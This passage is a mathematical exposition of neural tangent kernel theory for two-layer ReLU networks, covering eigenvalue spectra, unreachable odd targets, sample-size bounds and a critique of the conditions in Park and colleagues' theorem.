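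Their result is a problem for the bound exp(−t/(4d)) on the training error. The bound's rate does not depend on n, because Park and colleagues take the smallest eigenvalue of the same matrix to be at least 1/(5d). For a fixed dimension, that cannot hold once n is large enough.

### The spectrum of the two-layer ReLU kernel

To compute λ_ε for a given target one needs the actual eigenvalues. Park and colleagues derive all of them from classical formulas for spherical harmonics, but a shorter calculation gives the largest. Since arccos(z) = π/2 − arcsin(z), the kernel is

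κ(z) = z/4 + z·arcsin(z)/(2π) = z/4 + z²/(2π) + z⁴/(12π) + …

Apart from z/4, it contains only even powers of z. The calculation also uses these averages over the sphere: E[x_i²] = 1/d, E[x_i⁴] = 3/(d(d+2)), and, for i ≠ j, E[x_i x_j] = 0 and E[x_i² x_j²] = 1/(d(d+2)).

Take a linear function v·x first. The even powers of z contribute nothing, because an even function times an odd one averages to zero. The remaining term gives

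E_x'[(x·x')(v·x')]/4 = (v·x)/(4d).

All d independent linear functions therefore have the eigenvalue 1/(4d) exactly, and it is the largest in the spectrum.

For the constant function, the eigenvalue is the average of the kernel. The term z/4 averages to zero, and the averages of the even powers sum to 1/(2πd) + 1/(4πd(d+2)) + …, or about 1/(2πd).

For a quadratic function such as x_1x_2, expand (x·x')² and average it against x'_1x'_2. Only the cross term 2x_1x_2·x'_1x'_2 survives, so the z² part of the kernel returns

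2x_1x_2/(2πd(d+2)) = x_1x_2/(πd(d+2)).

Higher powers of z add a fraction of about 1/d to this, so the eigenvalue is about 1/(πd²). Similarly, the z⁴ term gives about 2/(πd⁴) at degree 4. The eigenvalue at any fixed even degree h shrinks like d^(−h).

The eigenvalue is exactly zero at every odd degree from 3 upwards. The even powers contribute nothing, as with linear functions, and neither does z/4, because it acts only on the linear part of a function.

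The table below gives the figures for inputs in 100 dimensions. The last column is ln 2/(2λ), the time the network takes to halve its error along a pattern of that degree.

| Degree | Independent patterns | Eigenvalue | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1 | 0.0016 | 220 |
| 1 (linear) | 100 | 0.0025 | 140 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 3.2×10⁻⁵ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 0 | Infinite |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 6.0×10⁻⁹ | 57 million |

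The large drops in eigenvalue between degrees make λ_ε sensitive to small parts of the target. With ε = 0.1, the tail must be below 0.025. A linear target has λ_ε = 1/(4d) and T_ε = 8d·log(2/ε), which is about 2,400. Suppose instead that a target of length 1 is linear except for a quadratic part that makes up one thousandth of its squared length. The quadratic part has length √0.001 = 0.032, just above the limit, so λ_ε falls to the quadratic eigenvalue and T_ε rises to about 190,000. But a network that had learned only the linear part would be within 0.032 of the target, which is already closer than the ε/2 = 0.05 the theorem requires. T_ε therefore overstates the time needed here by a factor of about eighty.

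### Decay rates when the dimension is fixed

The powers of d above apply when the degree is fixed and the dimension grows. Statisticians more often fix the dimension and ask how fast the eigenvalues fall down the list. On the sphere in d dimensions, the eigenvalue at even degree h falls like h^(−d), and the number of patterns up to degree h grows like h^(d−1). The i-th pattern therefore has degree of order i^(1/(d−1)) and eigenvalue of order i^(−d/(d−1)).

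In *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended this rate from the sphere to general input domains and distributions, under mild conditions. They credit Bietti and co-workers with proving it for uniform inputs on the sphere, for fully connected ReLU networks with two or more layers. If the inputs fill a region or surface of dimension k, the exponent is (k+1)/k, and for the sphere in d dimensions, k = d − 1. The eigenvalues l^(−2) of the worked example correspond to k = 1, where the inputs lie on an interval or a circle. The exponent is 1.11 for k = 9 and 1.01 for k = 99.

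Learning is harder in high dimension even though the spectrum falls more slowly there. A high-dimensional space has far more patterns of each degree, so a target of modest degree can include patterns much further down the list of eigenvalues. The power law also describes only the far end of that list. In 100 dimensions, the first 100 eigenvalues are all equal, and the quadratic eigenvalue is 50 times smaller than that of the constant.

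Li and colleagues also note that if the density of the inputs changes by a factor between c and C everywhere, each eigenvalue changes by a factor in the same range, so the eigenvalues decay at the same rate. But the eigenfunctions change too, and no such limit applies to the target's components along them. We can therefore know how fast the eigenvalues decay for a whole family of input distributions without knowing how a particular target is spread across the eigenfunctions.

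### Two targets under the same kernel

A target's components can matter far more than the kernel's eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are λ_l = l^(−2), and one target has squared components l^(−2) while another has l^(−1.2). The two targets look similar at small l. At l = 10, their squared components are 0.01 and 0.06.

Suppose the squared tail must fall to 0.01. For the first target, the squared tail beyond L is about 1/L, so L = 100. For the second, it is approximately the integral of l^(−1.2) from L to infinity, which is 5·L^(−0.2). This equals 0.01 when L^0.2 = 500, so L = 500⁵, or about 3×10¹³. A squared tail of 0.01 is a distance of 0.1, which corresponds to ε = 0.4 and T_ε = (2/λ_L)·log 5 = 3.2/λ_L.

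| Squared components | Patterns needed, L | λ_L | T_ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| l^(−2) | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 3.2×10⁴ |
| l^(−1.2) | 3.1×10¹³ | 1.0×10⁻²⁷ | 3.1×10²⁷ |

With steps of size 1 at a billion steps per second, the second target would take about 100 billion years.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the targets. Their squared lengths are 1.64 and 5.59, whereas the theorem requires a length of at most 1. Scaling both to length 1 lowers the number of patterns to 61 and 5.7 billion, and T_ε to about 1.2×10⁴ and 1.1×10²⁰, but the gap still looks almost as extreme.

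It is not an artefact of the proof either. If λ_l = l^(−b) and c_l² = l^(−1−a), the excess risk under the exact infinite-width flow falls like t^(−a/b), which is t^(−1/2) for the first target and t^(−1/10) for the second. Halving the excess risk therefore takes 4 times as long for the first target and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as long for the second. Only the ratio a/b matters for this rate, so a kernel with faster-falling eigenvalues also slows learning. With eigenvalues l^(−4), the first target would still need 100 patterns, but λ_L would be 10⁻⁸.

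Most earlier guarantees rule out such targets by assuming that the sum of c_l²/λ_l is finite, say equal to B². This is the squared norm ‖f*‖²_H that kernel ridge regression penalises, and it is infinite for both targets here. The assumption puts a floor under λ_ε. Because L_ε is the smallest index that works, the squared tail that still includes pattern L_ε exceeds ε²/16. Every eigenvalue in that tail is at most λ_ε, so the squared tail is at most λ_ε·B². Together these give

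λ_ε > ε²/(16B²), and hence T_ε < (32B²/ε²)·log(2/ε).

Park and colleagues drop the assumption, and their result no longer has the floor. Training time is finite for each target they cover, but no single limit holds for all of them, which they attribute to the no-free-lunch principle.

### Targets that no width can reach

Park and colleagues say that their theorem needs no assumption about the target except that it is bounded. The zero eigenvalues at odd degrees contradict this, and one can confirm the contradiction without any kernel theory. The ReLU satisfies max{0, z} = (z + |z|)/2, so their network computes

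f_W(x) = (1/(2√m))·Σ_j a_j (w_j·x) + (1/(2√m))·Σ_j a_j |w_j·x|.

The first sum is a linear function of x, and the second does not change when x becomes −x. The odd part of the network, [f_W(x) − f_W(−x)]/2, is therefore linear for every width and every choice of weights, and so for every method of training.

An odd cubic such as x_1x_2x_3 is orthogonal to all linear functions and to all even ones, so no network of this form can represent any of it. A starker example is the target f*(x) = sign(x_1x_2x_3), which equals 1 or −1 according to the signs of three coordinates. It is bounded by 1, has length 1 and is also odd and orthogonal to every linear function. For any weights,

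‖f_W − f*‖² = ‖f_W‖² + ‖f*‖² ≥ 1.

No network without biases can do better on this target f* than predicting zero everywhere. With unlimited data, the weights never move from their initial values because the initial gradient is zero. For neuron j, this gradient is proportional to the average of f*(x)·1{w_j·x > 0}·x, and the indicator equals (1 + sign(w_j·x))/2 for almost every x. The constant term contributes the average of f*(x)·x, which is zero because f* has no linear part. The sign term contributes the average of f*(x) times an even function, which is zero because f* is odd.

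Less contrived targets are also only partly learnable. For example, sign(x_1) indicates which side of a plane through the origin an input lies on. In high dimension, its linear part holds 2/π, or about 64%, of its squared length, and the remaining 36% cannot be learned.

The failure can go unnoticed on a finite sample. If no two inputs are parallel, a wide network can fit all n labels of the sign target, but when n is much larger than d, it has to do so mostly with its even part. If it learns the label 1 at x_i, it also predicts roughly 1 at −x_i, where the target is −1. The training error goes to zero while the excess risk stays at 1 or above.

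The error in the proof is in how it numbers the patterns. Park and colleagues themselves find the zero eigenvalues, but then treat φ_1, φ_2, …, listed by decreasing eigenvalue, as a complete set of functions. Infinitely many eigenvalues are positive, so the list never includes the patterns whose eigenvalue is zero. Every component of the sign target on this list is zero. By their definition, the tail is therefore zero from the start, with λ_ε = 1/(4d), and the theorem implies success at time 8d·log(2/ε). Su and Yang avoid the problem by defining the remainder as the target minus its projection onto the leading eigenspaces. For an unreachable target this remainder stays large, so their bound is true but uninformative.

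With the remainder defined this way, the approximation theorem can hold for any bounded target whose odd part is linear. This class is still broad because every even degree has a positive eigenvalue, but requiring the odd part to be linear does restrict the target.

### How biases repair this

The usual remedy is to give each neuron a trainable constant b_j, so that it computes max{0, w_j·x + b_j}. This is equivalent to appending a coordinate equal to 1 to every input. The odd part of the network is still linear in d + 1 dimensions, but the opposite of (x, 1) is (−x, −1), which is never an input, so this constraint no longer links the predictions at x and −x.

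The kernel changes accordingly. Su and Yang give it for biases that start as standard Gaussian numbers. The inner product of two extended inputs is 1 + z, and each has squared length 2, so in terms of the old kernel the new one is

K(z) = 2κ(u) = u/2 + u²/π + u⁴/(6π) + …, with u = (1 + z)/2.

Every power of u that appears has a positive coefficient, and expanding the powers of (1 + z)/2 produces all powers of z, including odd ones, with positive coefficients. The eigenvalue at degree h is positive if z^h has a positive coefficient and no higher power has a negative one. Components of every degree can therefore be learned, as Su and Yang state.

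Odd cubics can now be learned, but slowly. The coefficient of z³ in K(z) is 5/(36√3·π), or about 0.0255. Averaging z³ against x'_1x'_2x'_3 multiplies this by 6/(d(d+2)(d+4)), which gives an eigenvalue of about 0.15/d³. In 100 dimensions, with the higher powers included, the eigenvalue is 1.5×10⁻⁷, and the error along a cubic pattern halves every 2.3 million units of time, compared with about 16,000 for a quadratic pattern under the same kernel. Park and colleagues' proof does not carry over as it stands, because it relies on inputs spread uniformly over the whole sphere, and the extended inputs occupy only a slice of a larger sphere.

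## How many samples are needed

Training must last long enough to learn the pattern with eigenvalue λ_ε, but training longer on a finite sample also fits more noise. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how many patterns the network is fitting when training stops. Kernel theory measures this number by the effective dimension, which for the two-layer ReLU kernel gives a data requirement that grows roughly as 1/λ_ε. The condition in Park and colleagues' theorem is instead exponential in 1/(dλ_ε), and most of the difference comes from the method of proof.

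### Effective dimension and the inverse-eigenvalue law

Kernel ridge regression recovers the fraction λ_l/(λ_l + λ) of the target's component along pattern l. To recover at least half of a pattern, the regularisation level λ must be no larger than that pattern's eigenvalue. But the same λ applies to all the other patterns, and the regression fits noise along those too. In the idealised model of independent patterns used earlier, each component's estimate has noise variance σ²/n. Ridge regression multiplies the estimate by λ_l/(λ_l + λ), so the total variance is

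(σ²/n)·Σ_l (λ_l/(λ_l + λ))² ≤ σ²·N(λ)/n, with N(λ) = Σ_l λ_l/(λ_l + λ).

N(λ) is the effective dimension. A pattern adds almost 1 to it if its eigenvalue is far above λ, and almost nothing if its eigenvalue is far below λ. *On the Intrinsic Dimensions of Data in Kernel Learning* (Takhanov, 2026) traces the idea to Zhang (2002), with later development by Mendelson and by Caponnetto and De Vito.

Each term of N(λ) is at most λ_l/λ, so N(λ) is at most the sum of all the eigenvalues divided by λ. This sum is the trace of the kernel operator. It equals the average of κ(x, x), because κ(x, x') = Σ_l λ_l φ_l(x)φ_l(x') and each φ_l² averages to 1. For the two-layer ReLU kernel κ(x, x) = 1/2 at every input, which gives

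N(λ) ≤ 1/(2λ).

By the inverse-eigenvalue law, the upper limit on the effective dimension is inversely proportional to the target's eigenvalue. A linear target has eigenvalue 1/(4d), which gives a limit of 2d. A quadratic target has eigenvalue about 1/(πd²), which gives a limit of about πd²/2. The table compares the limit with the actual effective dimension for each degree in 100 dimensions, with λ set to that degree's eigenvalue.

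| Degree of the target | Independent patterns of that degree | Effective dimension N(λ) | Limit 1/(2λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 5,049 | 5,500 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 4.4 million | 13 million | 83 million |

In the first row, the 100 linear patterns contribute only 50, because ridge regression recovers half of each. Almost all the rest comes from the huge number of quadratic and higher-degree patterns, which each contribute very little.

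Gradient flow obeys an even simpler law. By time t it has recovered the fraction 1 − exp(−2λ_l t) of each estimate. This fraction is at most 1 and at most 2λ_l t, so its square is also at most 2λ_l t. Summing over the patterns and using the trace of 1/2 gives a variance of at most σ²t/n. Each unit of training time therefore adds at most σ²/n to the squared estimation error. To keep that error below (ε/2)² at the end of training, it is enough to have

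n = 4σ²T_ε/ε².

In 100 dimensions, with ε = 0.1 and labels that equal the target plus or minus 0.1 (so σ² = 0.01), a linear target has T_ε of about 2,400 and needs about 9,600 samples. A quadratic target has T_ε of about 190,000 and needs about 760,000. These figures are estimates, not guarantees, because they rely on the simplifications of the independent-pattern model.

### Why polynomials of degree k need about d^k samples

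The inverse-eigenvalue law gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed. For kernels that depend on the inputs only through x·x', a lower bound also holds, without any assumption about noise. These kernels are rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs in the same way leaves the kernel unchanged.

A kernel predictor that starts from zero is a weighted sum of the n functions κ(x_i·x), one for each training input. This is true of ridge regression at every λ and of gradient flow at every t. The predictor therefore lies in a space V of at most n dimensions, which depends on the inputs but not the labels. The part of the target outside V remains as error.

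Let D_k be the number of independent patterns of degree k, and let the target be any combination of them with length 1. If the inputs are uniform on the sphere, V has no preferred direction, so on average it captures the same share of every such target. The shares captured along D_k orthogonal patterns add up to at most n, the dimension of V. The average share is then at most n/D_k, and

average excess risk ≥ 1 − n/D_k.

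Since D_k is close to d^k/k! in high dimension, the predictor needs on the order of d^k samples to learn a target of degree k. In 100 dimensions, reaching an average excess risk of 0.01 requires at least 99 samples for a linear target, about 5,000 for a quadratic one and about 4.4 million for one of degree 4. No choice of regularisation or stopping time avoids this, because the predictor always lies in V.

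The upper limits of 2d and πd²/2 are thus within small constant factors of what any rotation-invariant kernel needs. They are this close because the linear patterns account for half of the trace and the quadratic patterns for about a third. When patterns near the chosen eigenvalue account for only a tiny share of the trace, 1/λ can be much larger than the effective dimension.

### Rates when the eigenvalues follow a power law

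The two targets compared earlier show how large that overstatement can be. Their kernel has eigenvalues λ_l = l^(−2), and L is again the number of patterns needed to reduce the squared tail to 0.01. With λ = λ_L = L^(−2), the effective dimension is the sum of 1/(1 + l²/L²), which is close to πL/2. The trace is π²/6, so the inverse-eigenvalue law gives an upper bound of 1.64·L² on the effective dimension. The last column gives the number of samples needed to reduce the variance to 0.01 when σ² = 1.

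| Squared components | Patterns needed, L | N(λ_L) | Trace divided by λ_L | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l^(−2) | 100 | 157 | 16,400 | 15,700 |
| l^(−1.2) | 3.1×10¹³ | 4.9×10¹³ | 1.6×10²⁷ | 4.9×10¹⁵ |

The law still holds here, but it overstates the number of samples needed by a factor of about L. The number needed grows with the number of patterns that must be fitted, which grows only as 1/√λ for this spectrum.

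Statisticians describe such problems with two exponents. The capacity condition concerns the kernel and requires its eigenvalues to fall like l^(−b) for some b > 1. The source condition concerns the target and requires

Σ_l c_l²/λ_l^s ≤ R²

for some s > 0. A larger s means that the target has less weight on patterns with small eigenvalues. The case s = 1 is the usual assumption that the target has finite kernel norm, and s close to zero allows almost any target. Caponnetto and De Vito developed the standard analysis of ridge regression under these conditions in 2007.

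The best rate follows from the balance used in the worked example. Every eigenvalue beyond L is at most λ_L, so the squared tail is at most R²·λ_L^s, which is of order L^(−bs). The variance of L fitted patterns is of order L/n. The two are equal when L = n^(1/(bs+1)), and the excess risk is then of order

n^(−bs/(bs+1)).

No method can do better over all targets that satisfy the condition, up to constants and logarithmic factors. For squared components l^(−1−a), the product bs can be arbitrarily close to a, and the direct calculation gives n^(−a/(a+1)), which is n^(−1/2) for the first target and n^(−1/6) for the second. Halving the excess risk takes 4 times as much data for the first target and 64 times as much for the second. This rate does not depend on b, so two kernels with the same eigenfunctions in the same order need about the same amount of data even if the eigenvalues of one fall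 much faster, although their training times differ.

This holds only if λ, or the stopping time, suits the target. In *Generalization of Wide Neural Networks*, Jin (2022) studied Gaussian process regression, the Bayesian counterpart of ridge regression, with eigenvalues and target coefficients that both decay as power laws. The two decay rates together determine the error rate, because Gaussian process regression uses λ = σ²/n whatever the target is. With that choice, the squared bias falls like n^(−a/b), provided a is less than 2b, and the variance falls like n^(−(1−1/b)). The error falls at the slower of these two rates. For b = 2, the first target still achieves n^(−1/2), but the second achieves only n^(−1/10), because λ = σ²/n is too heavy a penalty for a target with so much weight in its tail.

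When s = 1, the exponent b/(b+1) lies between 1/2 and 1. Takhanov derives the same exponent in a form that does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. The derivation uses the Kolmogorov width w(k), which is the largest distance from any of the functions κ(x, ·), one for each possible input x, to the k-dimensional space that best approximates them all. Takhanov proves that the eigenvalue at index 2k is at most w(k)²/k for every distribution of inputs on the domain, and that some distributions nearly reach this limit. On the sphere, the widths of the ReLU neural tangent kernel fall like k^(−1/(2d−2)), so the eigenvalues are at most of order k^(−d/(d−1)). The eigenvalues for the uniform distribution decay at this rate, so no other distribution on the sphere gives slower decay.

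With n samples in d dimensions, the resulting error bound for ridge regression with a fixed limit on the norm is about n^(−d/(2d−1)) for the ReLU kernel, or n^(−0.503) when d is 100. For a sufficiently wide Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall much faster, the bound is close to 1/n. In numerical experiments on fractal sets, Takhanov also found that the Laplace kernel behaves as if the data had fewer dimensions than their geometry suggests.

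A rate near n^(−1/2) in 100 dimensions is consistent with the d^k requirement because the kernel norm depends on the dimension. A pattern of length 1 has squared norm 1/λ_l, which in 100 dimensions is 400 for a linear pattern, about 32,000 for a quadratic one and about 170 million for one of degree 4. A bound that treats the norm as a constant leaves these factors out.

### How the estimation theorem compares two training runs

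Park and colleagues' estimation theorem is about networks of finite width, to which results about exact kernel regression do not automatically apply. If all the theorem's conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the network trained on n examples and the one trained on unlimited data differ by at most ε/2 at time T_ε.

Write Ŵ(t) for the weights trained on the sample and W(t) for those trained on unlimited data. The first step of the proof bounds the difference in predictions by the difference in weights:

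‖f̂_T − f_T‖ ≤ ‖Ŵ(T) − W(T)‖/√d.

Applying the ReLU to two numbers never increases the difference between them. The squared inner product of a fixed vector with a random point on the sphere is, on average, the vector's squared length divided by d.

The difference in weights is the accumulated difference between the two velocities, dŴ/dt and dW/dt. At later times Ŵ(t) depends on the sample, so comparing a sample average with an expectation would usually require a uniform bound over many possible weights. Park and colleagues avoid this by comparing the velocities at time zero, when both runs have the same weights and both networks output zero. Let G_0(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its initial weights. The two velocities are then twice the sample average and twice the expectation of the fixed function G_0(x)·y, so their difference shrinks like 1/√n without any uniform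 bound.

The remaining term is the change in each velocity since time zero. Most of this change comes from the residuals, the differences between labels and predictions, which shrink during training. Their rate of change is −2 times the kernel applied to the residuals. Substituting this rate gives an integral over two times, where we can again replace the values at the later time with those at time zero. Another substitution gives an integral over three times, and so on for U rounds. The set of U ordered times between 0 and T has volume T^U/U!. Since U! eventually grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power U, the remainder becomes negligible once U is large enough.

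At the end there are seven pieces, each of which must be at most ε/14. Two are small if U is large, and four are small if the network is wide enough. The seventh contains the sampling errors from all U rounds, and it is the one that determines the sample size. The corresponding condition is

2·Σ_u (2T_ε/d)^u/(u!·√⌊n/u⌋) ≤ ε/14, with u running from 1 to U.

Here ⌊n/u⌋ is n/u rounded down. It appears because the u-th sampling error averages over chains of u examples, and a sample of size n provides at most ⌊n/u⌋ chains that have no examples in common.

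### The sample size that the theorem requires

Park and colleagues discuss this condition for an almost entirely linear target, for which λ_ε = 1/(4d). The ratio T_ε/d is then 8·log(2/ε), which does not depend on d. They treat it as a constant and conclude that the condition adds no requirement beyond n ≥ d, apart from logarithmic factors. This describes how n scales with d, but the constant is very large.

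To evaluate it, write a = 2T_ε/d. Since n is much larger than u, one can replace √⌊n/u⌋ by √(n/u), which turns the sum into (1/√n)·Σ_u √u·a^u/u!. The terms a^u/u! add up to about e^a, and most of that total comes from u close to a, where √u is about √a. The condition becomes

2·√a·e^a/√n ≤ ε/14, or n ≥ (28/ε)²·a·e^(2a).

By the definition of T_ε, a = (4/(dλ_ε))·log(2/ε), and so e^(2a) = (2/ε)^(8/(dλ_ε)). For a linear target the exponent 8/(dλ_ε) is 32. With ε = 0.1, the numbers are

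- a = 16·log 20 = 47.9,
- e^(2a) = 20³² = 4.3×10⁴¹,
- (28/ε)²·a = 78,400·47.9 = 3.8×10⁶.

Their product is 1.6×10⁴⁸ samples. Even a loose accuracy of ε = 0.5 requires about 10²⁴ samples. The number of rounds, U, is also large because one of the remainders must satisfy (8T_ε/d)^U/U! ≤ ε/14. For ε = 0.1, this becomes 192^U/U! ≤ 1/140, which holds from U = 523 onwards. The sum therefore includes the large terms near u = 48.

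For a quadratic target in 100 dimensions, the exponent 8/(dλ_ε) is about 2,500 and the condition requires more than 10^3,200 samples. The earlier target with a tiny quadratic part has the same λ_ε, so the same figure applies.

The lemma behind this condition also contains a mistake. For u = 1, it bounds the distance between the sample average of G_0(x)·y and its expectation by 2/√(dn). For a wide network, the squared length of G_0(x) is about κ(x, x) = 1/2, so the root-mean-square distance is about √(E[y²]/(2n)), which exceeds the bound when d > 8/E[y²]. The proof rescales the terms by √d, stacks them as the rows of a matrix and assumes the matrix has norm at most 1, but each row alone has length about |y|·√(d/2). The lemma needs a new proof, though correcting the first term hardly affects the required n, because the terms near u = 48 dominate the sum. Those terms are also much larger than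 necessary, because each application of the kernel shrinks a function by a factor of at least 4d, while the condition allows only for a factor of d.

The proof also needs a smaller repair. To limit how far the neurons move on the sample, it bounds the training error by exp(−t/(4d)), which fails for large n. The proof only needs the training error never to rise, because each neuron's speed is then at most 4/√(md). By time T_ε, a neuron has therefore moved at most 4T_ε/√(md). For linear targets, this limit is larger than the published one only by a factor of log(2/ε).

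### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential arises because the proof adds up the sizes of terms that mostly cancel. At time T_ε, the infinite-width flow leaves a fraction exp(−2λ_1T_ε) of a linear target unlearned, where λ_1 = 1/(4d). For ε = 0.1 this fraction is e^(−12), or about 6×10⁻⁶. Its power series begins 1 − 12 + 72 − 288 and continues with alternating signs. With every term replaced by its absolute value, the series sums to e^12, or about 160,000. The proof generates a series of this kind by repeatedly going back to time zero, then removes the signs by applying the triangle inequality. It also uses 1/d in place of the largest eigenvalue, 1/(4d), which raises the 12 to 48. Since the sampling error falls only as 1/√n, n must grow as the square of e^48.

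A direct comparison of the two linearised runs avoids the series altogether. Let v be the change in the weights on unlimited data and v̂ the change on the sample, so that the predictions are f_t(x) = ⟨v, G_0(x)⟩ and f̂_t(x) = ⟨v̂, G_0(x)⟩. Subtracting the two training equations gives, for the difference D = v̂ − v,

dD/dt = 2s_t − (2/n)·Σ_i G_0(x_i)·⟨D, G_0(x_i)⟩,

where s_t is the sample average of G_0(x)·(y − f_t(x)) minus its expectation. The inner product of D with the last term is −(2/n)·Σ_i ⟨D, G_0(x_i)⟩², which is never positive. That term can therefore only bring the two runs closer together. Mathematicians call such a flow a contraction, since two copies of it that start from different weights never move apart. The length of D grows at a rate of at most 2‖s_t‖.

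The path f_t does not depend on the sample, so s_t is an ordinary sampling error at every time, and no uniform bound is necessary. At infinite width its mean square is at most E[‖G_0(x)‖²·(y − f_t(x))²]/n = R(f_t)/(2n). The risk never rises along the flow on unlimited data, and it starts at E[y²] ≤ 1, so this is at most 1/(2n). By time T, the root-mean-square length of D is at most 2T/√(2n). Converting weights to predictions multiplies a length by at most √λ_1 = 1/(2√d), which gives

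‖f̂_T − f_T‖ ≤ T/√(2dn)

in root mean square. The right-hand side is at most ε/2 when n ≥ 2T²/(dε²). Substituting T_ε turns this into

n ≥ 8·log²(2/ε)/(dλ_ε²ε²).

For the linear target in 100 dimensions with ε = 0.1, this is about 1.1×10⁷ samples, compared with 1.6×10⁴⁸ from the published condition. For a quadratic target it is about 7×10¹⁰. By Markov's inequality, dividing n by δ is enough to guarantee the bound with probability at least 1 − δ.

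This calculation covers only the linearised network. A theorem about the actual network would also need terms for the movement of its neurons, which depend on the width. The calculation is also cruder than the effective-dimension estimate, because n grows as 1/λ_ε² instead of 1/λ_ε. But it removes the exponential with a few lines of algebra, so the figure of 10⁴⁸ is not evidence that such networks need that much data.

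### Fast eigenvalue decay can lower the requirement

Goel and Klivans (2017) proved in *Eigenvalue Decay Implies Polynomial-Time Learnability for Neural Networks* that fast eigenvalue decay can reduce the number of samples needed, even though patterns with small eigenvalues take more data to learn. Their setting is agnostic, so the labels can be arbitrary and the aim is an expected squared error within ε of the best network in a given class. They choose a kernel that can approximate every network in the class by a function with squared norm at most B. In earlier bounds the number of samples grew linearly with B, and for many classes of ReLU networks B is exponential in the accuracy or the dimension. They cite a result by Shamir that gradient-based methods cannot avoid this linear growth for linear prediction in general.

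Goel and Klivans also assume that the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, divided by n, decay quickly. This assumption concerns only the inputs. If the eigenvalues fall like i^(−p), the number of samples needed is of order B^(1/p)/ε^(2+3/p), apart from logarithmic factors. If they fall exponentially, it is of order log(B)/ε². For B = 10¹² and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and those logarithmic factors, this gives about 3×10⁹ samples for p = 2, 30,000 for p = 6, and 2,800 for exponential decay.

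Goel and Klivans's proof works by compression. If a small part of the training set and a short string of bits are enough to reconstruct a predictor, there are too few such predictors for one to match the training labels by luck, so the predictor's training error must be close to its risk. When the eigenvalues fall fast, a few well-chosen columns of the kernel matrix approximate the whole matrix, and they use these columns to write down a short approximate solution of the ridge regression problem. The exponent 1/p agrees with the effective dimension N(λ), which is of order λ^(−1/p) for eigenvalues i^(−p), and so of order (B/ε)^(1/p) at λ = ε/B.

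The apparent conflict with the inverse-eigenvalue law disappears once the target is fixed. If the target is the single pattern at index L, with eigenvalue L^(−p), its squared norm is B = L^p, so B^(1/p) = L for every p. Faster decay makes the norm larger but reduces the number of samples needed for a given norm, and the two effects cancel. Fast decay reduces the data requirement when it leaves fewer patterns to fit, or when B stays the same.

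The assumption is demanding for the networks Goel and Klivans study. For ℓ hidden ReLU neurons feeding a single ReLU output, their polynomial-time guarantee needs eigenvalues that fall like i^(−ℓ/ε). With five hidden neurons and ε = 0.1, the exponent is 50. They point out that studies have often observed eigenvalue decay in real data. For uniform inputs in high dimension, however, the decay is slow. The exponent of the ReLU tangent kernel on the sphere in 100 dimensions is only 1.01, so B^(1/p) is almost as large as B.

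Even slow eigenvalue decay can help when a method requires the error to shrink faster than a set rate. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an input variable contributes to a prediction. Its statistical framework requires the distance between the fitted and the best predictor to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), so the squared distance must shrink faster than n^(−1/2). By assuming eigenvalue decay for the neural tangent features, the paper improves an earlier error rate of order n^(−1/2) to a strictly faster one. Under the source condition with s = 1, any b above 1 meets the requirement, since b/(b+1) is then larger than 1/2.

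### The best current bounds for trained networks

The optimal kernel rates now extend to trained two-layer ReLU networks. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved this as part of a study of problems in which one regression is nested inside another. Their networks have biases in both layers, all the weights are trainable, and the inputs have p coordinates. The distribution of the inputs must have a bounded density, but it need not be uniform. If the target satisfies the source condition with exponent s and gradient flow stops at time

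t = n^((p+1)/(s(p+1)+p)),

the expected excess risk is at most of order (log n)⁴·n^(−s(p+1)/(s(p+1)+p)). This is the rate n^(−bs/(bs+1)) for the kernel's decay exponent b = (p+1)/p, so it is optimal up to the logarithmic factor.

Their proof shows that a wide enough network stays close to exact kernel regression throughout training, then applies the known rates for that regression. It therefore needs no term-by-term expansion in time, and the number of samples and the width are both polynomial. The estimator outputs zero on rare events in which the network might leave the kernel regime. This prevents arbitrarily large errors, which allows a result that holds with high probability to be turned into one about the average.

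For s up to 1 and inputs from a regular region such as a ball or cube, the source condition requires the target to have s(p+1)/2 derivatives with finite average square, where a fractional number of derivatives interpolates between whole ones. A target with one derivative has s = 2/(p+1), and the excess risk falls like n^(−2/(2+p)). With four inputs this is n^(−1/3), which is the best possible rate. The bound of Huang and colleagues guarantees a much slower rate.

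The theorem requires s to be above 1/(p+1), which corresponds to more than half a derivative. This narrowly excludes functions that jump, such as sign(x_1), whereas Park and colleagues meant to cover every bounded target. In return, El Khoury and colleagues obtain a rate that holds for all targets with the same s and R. The stopping time depends on s, which is usually unknown, so in practice one would have to choose the stopping time by testing on held-out data.

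They also ran simulations with two inputs and targets that have a cusp, for which s is known to be just below 0.70, 0.83 or 0.97. The predicted exponents are 0.51, 0.56 and 0.59. The measured curves followed these slopes as the sample size rose from 100 to 25,600. This evidence is indirect because the curves show, after subtracting a constant, how close the nested optimisation came to a stationary point, rather than the excess risk of a single network.

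These rates describe large n at a fixed number of inputs, p. The constants may depend on p in ways the theorem does not specify, so the theorem cannot replace the d^k calculation in high dimensions. The exponents also become very small in high dimensions. For targets with one derivative and 99 inputs, the excess risk falls like n^(−2/101), so halving it takes 2^50.5 ≈ 1.6×10¹⁵ times as much data. This rate is optimal for that class of targets, so improving it requires further assumptions about the target or the inputs.

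## How wide the network must be

The rates for kernel regression apply to a trained network only if it is wide enough to behave like regression with the fixed kernel κ. A finite network's kernel differs from κ because its weights are initialised at random and because they change during training. Both differences shrink as the network widens, but the difference caused by training shrinks much more slowly and accounts for most of the width that published theorems require.

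### From moving neurons to a drifting kernel

Training relies on the kernel eigenvalue λ_ε. If the network's operator H_t differs from H by more than λ_ε, the pattern with that eigenvalue may have no guaranteed rate of learning. Park and colleagues therefore require that the two differences together reduce the decay rate by at most half.

The random draw, which is the easier part, changes the operator by at most 5√(log(2m)/m). The proof needs four times this to be below λ_ε, so m must be at least 400·log(2m)/λ_ε². For a linear target in 1,000 dimensions, this requires about 1.7×10¹¹ neurons.

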